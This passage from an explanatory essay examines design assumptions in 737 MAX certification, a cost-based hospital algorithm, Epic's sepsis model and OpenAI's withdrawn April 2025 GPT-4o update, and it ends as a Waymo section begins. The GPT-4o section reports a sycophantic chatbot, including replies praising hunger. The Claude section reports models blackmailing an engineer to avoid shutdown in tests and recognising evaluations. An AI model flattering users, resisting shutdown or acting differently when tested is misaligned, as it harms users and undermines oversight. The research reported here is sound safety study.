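When Boeing and the FAA reexamined the stabilizer system against this requirement, they found that an extremely rare failure in a flight control computer could also move the stabilizer, and that the crew would have had to respond in time. This failure had played no part in the accidents. Boeing added a monitor that compares the aircraft's two flight control computers and stops a false command.

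The new evaluations were closer to normal service than the original simulator test. Boeing and the FAA used two-person crews that included airline pilots, chosen to represent a range of experience. Airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union also took part in a joint evaluation of the proposed training. The FAA required measurements of the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand, because of concerns that this had been a problem in the accidents. Boeing showed that the force met the requirements up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed.

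### What changed in the rules, and what did not

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's original certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee accepted that the aircraft was compliant and concluded that the regulatory system was therefore "fundamentally flawed". That system has taken much longer to change than the aircraft.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in 2020, prohibits the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. Manufacturers must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method. But the prohibition begins only after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review of such assumptions, and the act sets no deadline for those regulations.

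In August 2024, the FAA wrote the three hazard classes into its regulations and explicitly banned designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. Aircraft must also give crews information about unsafe conditions in time for them to act. The FAA expected little extra cost, because European rules or industry practice already required most of this. For the same reason, the new rule would probably not have prevented the MCAS design. The ban applies only to catastrophic failures, and Boeing had used its assumptions about pilots to put MCAS in a lower class. The accompanying guidance does cover how manufacturers should identify and justify their assumptions, which the FAA included in response to a 2014 NTSB recommendation.

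Some of the old assumptions remain in the regulations. The 2024 rule still requires that pilots be able to "readily" counteract probable malfunctions of the flight controls. The FAA also did not change the section on automatic stability systems such as MCAS. That section lets a manufacturer rely on pilots to override a failure by moving the controls "in the normal sense", without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing's first two assumptions came from this provision. Manufacturers asked for a revision, but the FAA considered it unnecessary and said it was still discussing guidance with other authorities.

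In 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alarm that might accompany a failure, and the FAA to develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also asked for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first. The FAA listed four NTSB recommendations that its 2024 rule addressed, all made before these seven.

Another proposal came from a committee that the US Department of Transportation had appointed to review certification. The committee suggested that manufacturers give airlines the assumptions and conclusions in their safety assessments, then use the airlines' experience to check them. At Warsaw, an exchange like this might have exposed the conflict between Airbus's and Lufthansa's limits on landing speed. In response to the committee's human factors proposals, the FAA (2022) promised to evaluate its existing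 rules and standards on how people and machines interact. The 2024 rule does not require manufacturers to share their assumptions with airlines.

In 2023, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reported that no guidance existed on how to check a hazard assessment's assumptions about crews. It recommended that the industry develop methods for checking these assumptions, measuring realistic response times and choosing representative pilots. In December 2025, GAMA published *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests*, which addresses the choice of pilots.

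The paper recommends certification tests with three to five crews, including the regulator's. Some pilots should have close to the minimum experience for the aircraft and others more than 3,000 flight hours. Where practical, they should come from at least two or three different geographical, cultural or language backgrounds. Test pilots who helped design the system or plan the test should not take part. The crews should receive enough training to rule out ignorance as the cause of their mistakes, but the training should not emphasize one alarm so much that they expect it. GAMA warns that airline pilots who repeat demanding failures in a simulator may get tired, lose confidence or learn responses that are wrong for the aircraft they normally fly.

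The recommendations would have improved Boeing's original test, but they are voluntary, and GAMA allows substitutes when airline pilots are unavailable. GAMA also states in its paper that no other detailed criteria exist for selecting representative pilots, so manufacturers had no binding criteria at the start of 2026.

Even a well-chosen group of five crews can reveal only common problems. If one crew in three would lose control after a particular failure, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. If only one crew in ten would lose control, all five will succeed about 59% of the time. Observers may still learn a lot from watching crews struggle and recover, as Suchman did from watching people use a photocopier. But a test of this size cannot establish that only one crew in 10,000 would fail, so a manufacturer that needs pilots to be that reliable has to change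 the design.

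## Medical cost used as a measure of medical need

Boeing could cite regulations and guidance for its assumptions about pilots. The designers of a program that learns from data can make an equally important assumption just by choosing what it predicts. US hospitals used one such program to find patients who needed extra help. It scored each patient by predicting how much their care would cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared these scores with patients' health and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

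The extra help came from "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals try to choose the patients who will benefit most. They assume these are the patients with the greatest needs and use software to predict those needs. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

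The algorithm in the study used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who decided whether the program would help them.

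In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement (R) was to give extra help to the patients who needed it most, and the specification (S) was to predict cost accurately. Because cost was a proxy for need, the domain knowledge (K) had to include the claim that patients with equal costs are equally ill, whichever group they belong to.

### Equal scores and unequal health

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm closely, but Obermeyer's group had one algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was predicting and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

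At the score that automatically qualified patients, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier research, the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

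The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They took the white patient just above the cutoff and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The often-quoted second figure doesn't predict what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used race to choose the swaps and relied on the number of conditions patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. The experiments with new algorithms, described below, produced a smaller change.

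### Why the usual test passed

A standard test of a risk score is calibration, which asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. For cost, the condition is:

**average cost at a given score among Black patients = average cost at that score among white patients**

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar medical costs. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the algorithm's predictions against actual costs would have found almost no racial bias.

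An invented example shows how a score can pass this test and still be wrong about need. Groups A and B each have 50 patients. In each group, ten patients have one chronic condition, ten have two, and so on up to five. Group A's patients receive $2,000 of care a year for each condition. Group B's patients have more trouble getting care and receive only $1,000 for each. Nobody's health changes from year to year, so a program can predict every patient's cost perfectly from last year's bills, without knowing the patient's group. The hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $4,000.

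| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Extra help in group A | Cost in group B | Extra help in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | No | $1,000 | No |
| 2 | $4,000 | Yes | $2,000 | No |
| 3 | $6,000 | Yes | $3,000 | No |
| 4 | $8,000 | Yes | $4,000 | Yes |
| 5 | $10,000 | Yes | $5,000 | Yes |

A patient with a predicted cost of $4,000 costs exactly $4,000 in either group, so the score is perfectly calibrated for cost. But at that score, a group A patient has two conditions and a group B patient has four. Using this score, the hospital helps 40 people from group A and 20 from group B. If it gave the same 60 places to everyone with at least three conditions, it would help 30 from each group. Improving the cost predictions could not correct this difference, because they are already perfect.

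Obermeyer's group found that among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The group could not determine the causes from its data, but earlier research suggested several, including trouble with transportation or child care, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. In one trial that randomly assigned doctors to Black patients, patients who saw a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

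*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that both the algorithm and its use of cost as a measure would have passed conventional tests of validity. This is true of tests that compare predictions with recorded costs. But Obermeyer's group found the problem by running an ordinary calibration test with health instead of cost as the outcome, using data from the hospital's own records.

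### What happened when the target changed

The manufacturer had reasons to choose cost. Insurance claims record it precisely, and hospitals run these programs partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But care management programs mainly prevent medical crises, and increase spending on services such as primary care. A patient's total cost is therefore a questionable guide to how much the program can help.

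To find out how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different one. They used two-thirds of the patients for training and the rest for testing. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
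|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. None of the three algorithms used race. A developer who compared only their overall accuracy might have considered them all acceptable, and would have had little reason to suspect that the choice affected Black patients so much.

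The hospital's doctors made the final decisions for many patients, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions, within the same score groups, would have made it 26.9%. Designers who assumed that doctors would compensate for a poor score would have been wrong, as Boeing was in its assumptions about pilots.

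After finishing its analysis, Obermeyer's group contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of about 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in this dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same data and training method but changed the target to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the paper appeared, they were planning to build an improved version for hospitals.

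The 84% figure is strong evidence that the target caused most of the measured bias, but weaker evidence about how well the new score would identify need. The new target included health, and the researchers judged the result by a count of chronic conditions, so the improvement may partly reflect a close match between the target and the test. That count is itself a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The experiments also did not test the hospitals' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the program.

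### Five ways to leave out the surroundings

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), published months before the Obermeyer study, criticized research on fair machine learning for examining a program's inputs and outputs but not its surroundings. Computer scientists call this kind of simplification abstraction. The paper describes five "traps" that abstraction creates, illustrating them mostly with programs that advise judges on whether to release a defendant before trial.

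The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system in which a goal such as fairness has to be met. A developer may guarantee that a risk score treats racial groups equally at certain thresholds, but the guarantee can fail if judges follow the score in some cases and ignore it in others. The cost algorithm is a clear example, because its designers could test it thoroughly against insurance claims without examining how patients obtained care or what doctors did with the scores.

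The formalism trap is to treat a concept such as fairness as if a formula could capture its full meaning. Journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had error rates that differed by race. Northpointe, its maker, replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that a score can satisfy both standards only in special cases, such as when its predictions are perfect. They add that a program can meet either standard and still preserve a bias in the recorded outcomes. The medical algorithm was calibrated for cost, so it preserved the existing difference in spending.

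The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best remedy may involve no new technology. Changing the algorithm's target could give Black patients more places in a program, but they would still receive less care for the same illnesses outside it. Hospitals could work on reducing that difference directly. Because they would still need some way to allocate a limited number of places, avoiding the trap means doing more than repairing the score, though not necessarily abandoning it.

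The portability trap is reusing a program where its assumptions do not hold, as Ariane 5's engineers did. Selbst's group borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French electrical equipment that failed in West Africa because its engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for the electricity. The ripple effect trap is failing to anticipate how a new tool will change the behavior and values of the people around it. For example, a court that introduces a score for dangerousness may begin to give less weight to rehabilitation. The Obermeyer study does not clearly show either trap, but the sepsis model described below illustrates both.

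Selbst's group recommend considering the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. They acknowledge that nobody can design for every social circumstance, and suggest including at least one social element along with the technical ones. The designer still has to choose that element, and could easily pick the wrong one.

The two papers disagree less about technical remedies than they seem to. Obermeyer's group concluded that biases of this kind "are fixable" by changing the target, while Selbst's group doubted that programmers could achieve fairness by adjusting programs. But Selbst's group mostly meant adjustments that enforce a chosen formula on a program's data or predictions. Enforcing calibration for cost, for example, would have changed almost nothing here. Changing the target was a technical fix that worked, but the researchers had to know how Black patients' access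 to care affected their bills to see that it was needed.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

The cost algorithm had the same flaw in every hospital where Black patients received less care for the same illness. Another program performed poorly when hospitals outside its original data tested it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that regularly scored each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

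Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

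Epic's first sepsis model had a problem with its target as well as with the move to new hospitals. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside study that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83. The model also used antibiotic orders as a sign of risk, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Dutta's group cites another evaluation in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

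Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune with their own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organizations still used the original. Researchers published three evaluations of the new version in 2026:

| Where | Tuned to local records | What the researchers varied | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems | Yes | The health system | 0.82 to 0.92 |
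| Mass General Brigham | Yes | The definition of sepsis | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Tufts Medicine | No | The way of counting predictions | 0.53 to 0.86 |

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, but its results still depended on local conditions. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed one of 37, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have missed many more cases. The model also cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude sepsis cases that began in that hour before a count was available. These made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and about 10% at Emory. The model's usefulness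 therefore depends partly on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works.

The same study describes how an alert might make its own prediction appear correct. The study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert might prompt a doctor to place those orders. The researchers thought a large effect unlikely because the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived. But the old version had already been sending alerts at all four systems, so a comparison with that period can't measure the effect of having alerts at all.

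Dutta's group avoided this problem by running the model silently, without showing its scores to staff. They compared three established definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 encounters. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition, and the AUC also varied. A hospital therefore has to decide what counts as sepsis before it can judge whether the model works.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, kept the definition constant and changed the unit they evaluated. The usual method, which takes each patient's highest score, gave an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24. When they also simulated muting a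 patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to reduce interruptions, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often had a false alert early in their stay, and the muting that followed could suppress a later, correct one.

Results at Tufts may be unusually poor because the hospitals there had not tuned the model. For individual predictions over the next 8 or 12 hours, the other two groups found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 under Sepsis-3, the definition also used at Tufts. None of the three studies measured whether the new version saved lives. Dutta's group found one earlier study that linked the original model's alerts to fewer sepsis deaths. However, that study compared periods before and after the alerts began, and greater awareness might have led staff to diagnose milder cases.

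### What US rules require

Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital check the sepsis model on its own patients, and note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without this check. Federal device rules do not always require an evaluation in use, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, revised its interpretation of the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that excluded software does not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after it goes on the market. Other federal and state rules may still apply.

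Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion. One, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical decisions among the uses that make FDA oversight more likely, which matters for tools that warn of emergencies such as sepsis.

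The FDA moved toward lighter regulation in January 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that the agency chose not to enforce device rules for certain prediction software. According to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), the agency withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it revised its guidance on decision support. The withdrawal removed no legal obligation because such documents are only advisory.

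The criterion about independent review assumes that operators can catch errors by checking individual recommendations. This review can protect a patient when the doctor sees that a recommendation relies on a wrong diagnosis or an outdated test, but it would have done little about the cost algorithm. A doctor who reviewed one patient's score would have found real bills and a reasonable prediction of the next year's spending. Researchers could see the difference between Black and white patients only by comparing thousands of scores with a separate measure of health.

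## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on a proxy, users' approval of individual answers, just as the hospital program's designers had used medical cost as a proxy for need.

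About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Some of the updated model's replies were only embarrassing, but others validated users' doubts, fueled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test that Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about feeling hungry and dizzy. ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger.

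OpenAI explained the episode twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, an explanation the software developer Simon Willison called "relatively thin". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, described the training and the decision to release the update. Willison (2025) compared this second account to a good postmortem of a service outage. It is still the company's own account, and OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

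### How approval became part of the reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then fine-tune it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and several reward signals score each one. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Each signal measures a quality of a response, such as whether it is correct, helpful or safe, whether users like it, or whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. Designers choose the signals and how much weight each one gets, but they don't directly write the behavior that results.

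The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

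An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and a model writes one candid reply and one flattering one. The primary signal gives the candid reply 8 points and the flattering reply 6. The approval signal gives them 5 and 9, respectively.

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favors |
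|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 | Candid |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | Candid |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattering |

The result reverses once approval has more than a third of the weight, even though the primary signal still scores the candid reply higher by the same margin. Several small changes can have the same effect. If two changes each move 20% of the weight to signals that reward flattery this much, a developer who tests them separately will miss the reversal they cause together. OpenAI similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

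The company gave no actual weights. It also described no experiment in which it removed only the ratings signal. Its explanation is therefore plausible but less certain than the one for Ariane 5, where investigators reproduced the failure.

### The decision to release

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users trying to cause direct harm, and with subjects such as suicide and health. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.

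Expert testers also spent time talking with the model. They did not identify sycophancy as a problem. Some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style, and a few thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no launch test measured it. Company researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the launch process.

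OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions. It chose the test results, mainly because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The good results were weaker evidence than they appeared. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. A model whose training rewarded thumbs-ups will tend to get them in a trial too, whether or not its answers help anybody. Apollo's throttle simulation had the same defect, because it used the same incorrect engine delay as the code it was testing. The testers' impressions depended less on users' approval, so they may have been stronger evidence than the number of testers suggested.

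The decision is easier to fault in hindsight. A report that something feels slightly off gives a manager little to act on, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt the same way about earlier updates that turned out well.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

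### Approval of an answer and benefit to a person

OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions. To reward it for this based on user ratings, OpenAI had to assume that answers users approve of also benefit them. This assumption belongs in K, the designers' description of the world, and it is often true. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. For example, someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it before rating the answer.

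Flattery works especially well when the user can't check the answer. A person who asks whether they treated a friend badly, for example, may simply rate how the answer felt. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, so that the models' answers look better without being better.

The assumption had also become less reliable as people changed how they used ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A rule that worked well enough for coding questions was now affecting answers about marriages and family arguments.

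People usually rate an answer before they know its consequences. A user may act on bad advice and regret it months later, or a friendship may end because neither person apologized. Repeated agreement may also gradually strengthen a false belief, and a person may come to consult the chatbot instead of friends who would disagree. A rating of a single answer can't reflect any of this. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and it promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with advice that users come to regret, but it may not help with dependence, because someone who relies on a flattering chatbot could remain satisfied with it.

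### Experiments on users' judgment

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how readily 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong, choosing only posts where the voters had judged the writer at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. When the researchers gave the models 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, including deception and forgery, 47% of the replies that took a clear position affirmed the user's action.

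The Decoder describes one of the questions, from someone who had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and faulted the park for not providing cans.

The 51% figure shows that the models frequently supported people whom a large group of strangers on Reddit had judged to be at fault. It doesn't measure how often the models are wrong in ordinary conversations, because Reddit voters are not an authority on right and wrong and the researchers chose posts where the vote had gone against the writer.

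Cheng's group then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit posts, then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the voters that it was wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had designed one version of the chatbot to be about as sycophantic as commercial models and another to be non-sycophantic. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

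| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Participants' own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

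A warm tone made no significant difference to these effects, and neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply, so making a chatbot sound colder or labeling its answers as AI is unlikely to solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same name, which reported the first and third experiments, suggests that the effects may arise partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

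Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies. According to the preprint, they rated these replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. A developer who used those ratings as a reward would be training a model to give the replies that left people less willing to apologize. The ratings also leave out the views of the other person in the conflict, who might have received the apology.

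The experiments are good evidence that approval and benefit can diverge, but they have limits. Every group received advice, so part of the difference may come from critical replies making people more willing to apologize. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized. The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts, the setting closest to normal use. Each participant had only one exchange or conversation, so the results can't show whether the effects fade or accumulate over months.

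### How developers test for sycophancy now

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback.

By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described fixed tests for known failures, including violations of the Model Spec, along with monitoring of real use and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. The company also takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue them from the same point. This could reveal sycophancy that builds up during a conversation, which separate questions would miss, but it can't show what the user did afterwards. OpenAI calls its evaluations proxies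 and warns that a model may recognize a test and behave differently.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists sycophancy among the failures that automated auditing tools can quantify. One such tool, Petri, examines a model's behavior over several turns of conversation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Petri to check remedies devised by AI agents. The agents worked on ten failures that benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. They searched the research literature, proposed training methods and tested them in runs of about 30 minutes, aiming to improve scores on public benchmarks. Their best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to Petri's audits, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods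 also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

These results suggest that developers can now reduce sycophancy with fairly little effort once they have a good test for it. OpenAI's launch process had no such test in April 2025.

Scores for recent models are harder to interpret. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, gives automated misalignment scores from Anthropic's documentation: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Lower is better, but the scores measure misbehavior overall, so they don't show how sycophantic each model is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that the models' growing awareness of being tested makes the trend less clear. The percentages from the study by Cheng's group don't describe current models either, because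 the 11 models it tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### When the reward persists and the intention does not

The A320's spoilers stayed shut at Warsaw because of a rule its designers had chosen, and an engineer could find that rule in the specification. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule that ChatGPT should flatter people, and the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. ChatGPT flattered people anyway because its behavior depended on what the reward signals had favored during training.

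This makes such a system harder to repair. After the Warsaw crash, Airbus could change the braking logic, but OpenAI had no faulty line of code to correct. It added instructions to the system prompt and then replaced the whole model with an earlier version.

One possible remedy is to train the intention into the model more directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic after finding that Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that this happened mainly because most of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, and good behavior there had not carried over to situations where the model could use tools and act on its own.

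The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in situations that closely resembled the tests. Its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on these matched their best results with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

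Training on cases that resemble a test can also make the test less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the newer methods. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have missed this difference.

Kutasov's group also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training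 could adopt different values, depending on which specification was described in documents they had been trained on beforehand. Evidently, examples of good behavior don't fully determine which principle a model learns from them, and explaining the principle can help.

These methods might not have prevented the GPT-4o problem. Kutasov's group does not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if training encouraged it. Developers still need a way to make the rewards agree with the constitution. The experiments also used mainly small and medium-sized models and a limited set of scenarios.

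Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, is less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. This is compatible with the account from Kutasov's group, which was reporting the methods that had generalized best. Lindsey also expects tests based on a model's answers and written reasoning to become less informative, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

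## Waymo's robotaxis, 2025 and 2026

Robotaxis also affect people who never booked a ride, such as an ambulance crew stuck behind one, whereas ChatGPT's flattery mainly affected people who had chosen to use it. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that crash less often than human drivers do. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many of the taxis stopped in traffic and waited for staff to confirm that they could go. Some blocked firefighters and an ambulance. The cars were following a rule Waymo had adopted when its service was much smaller.

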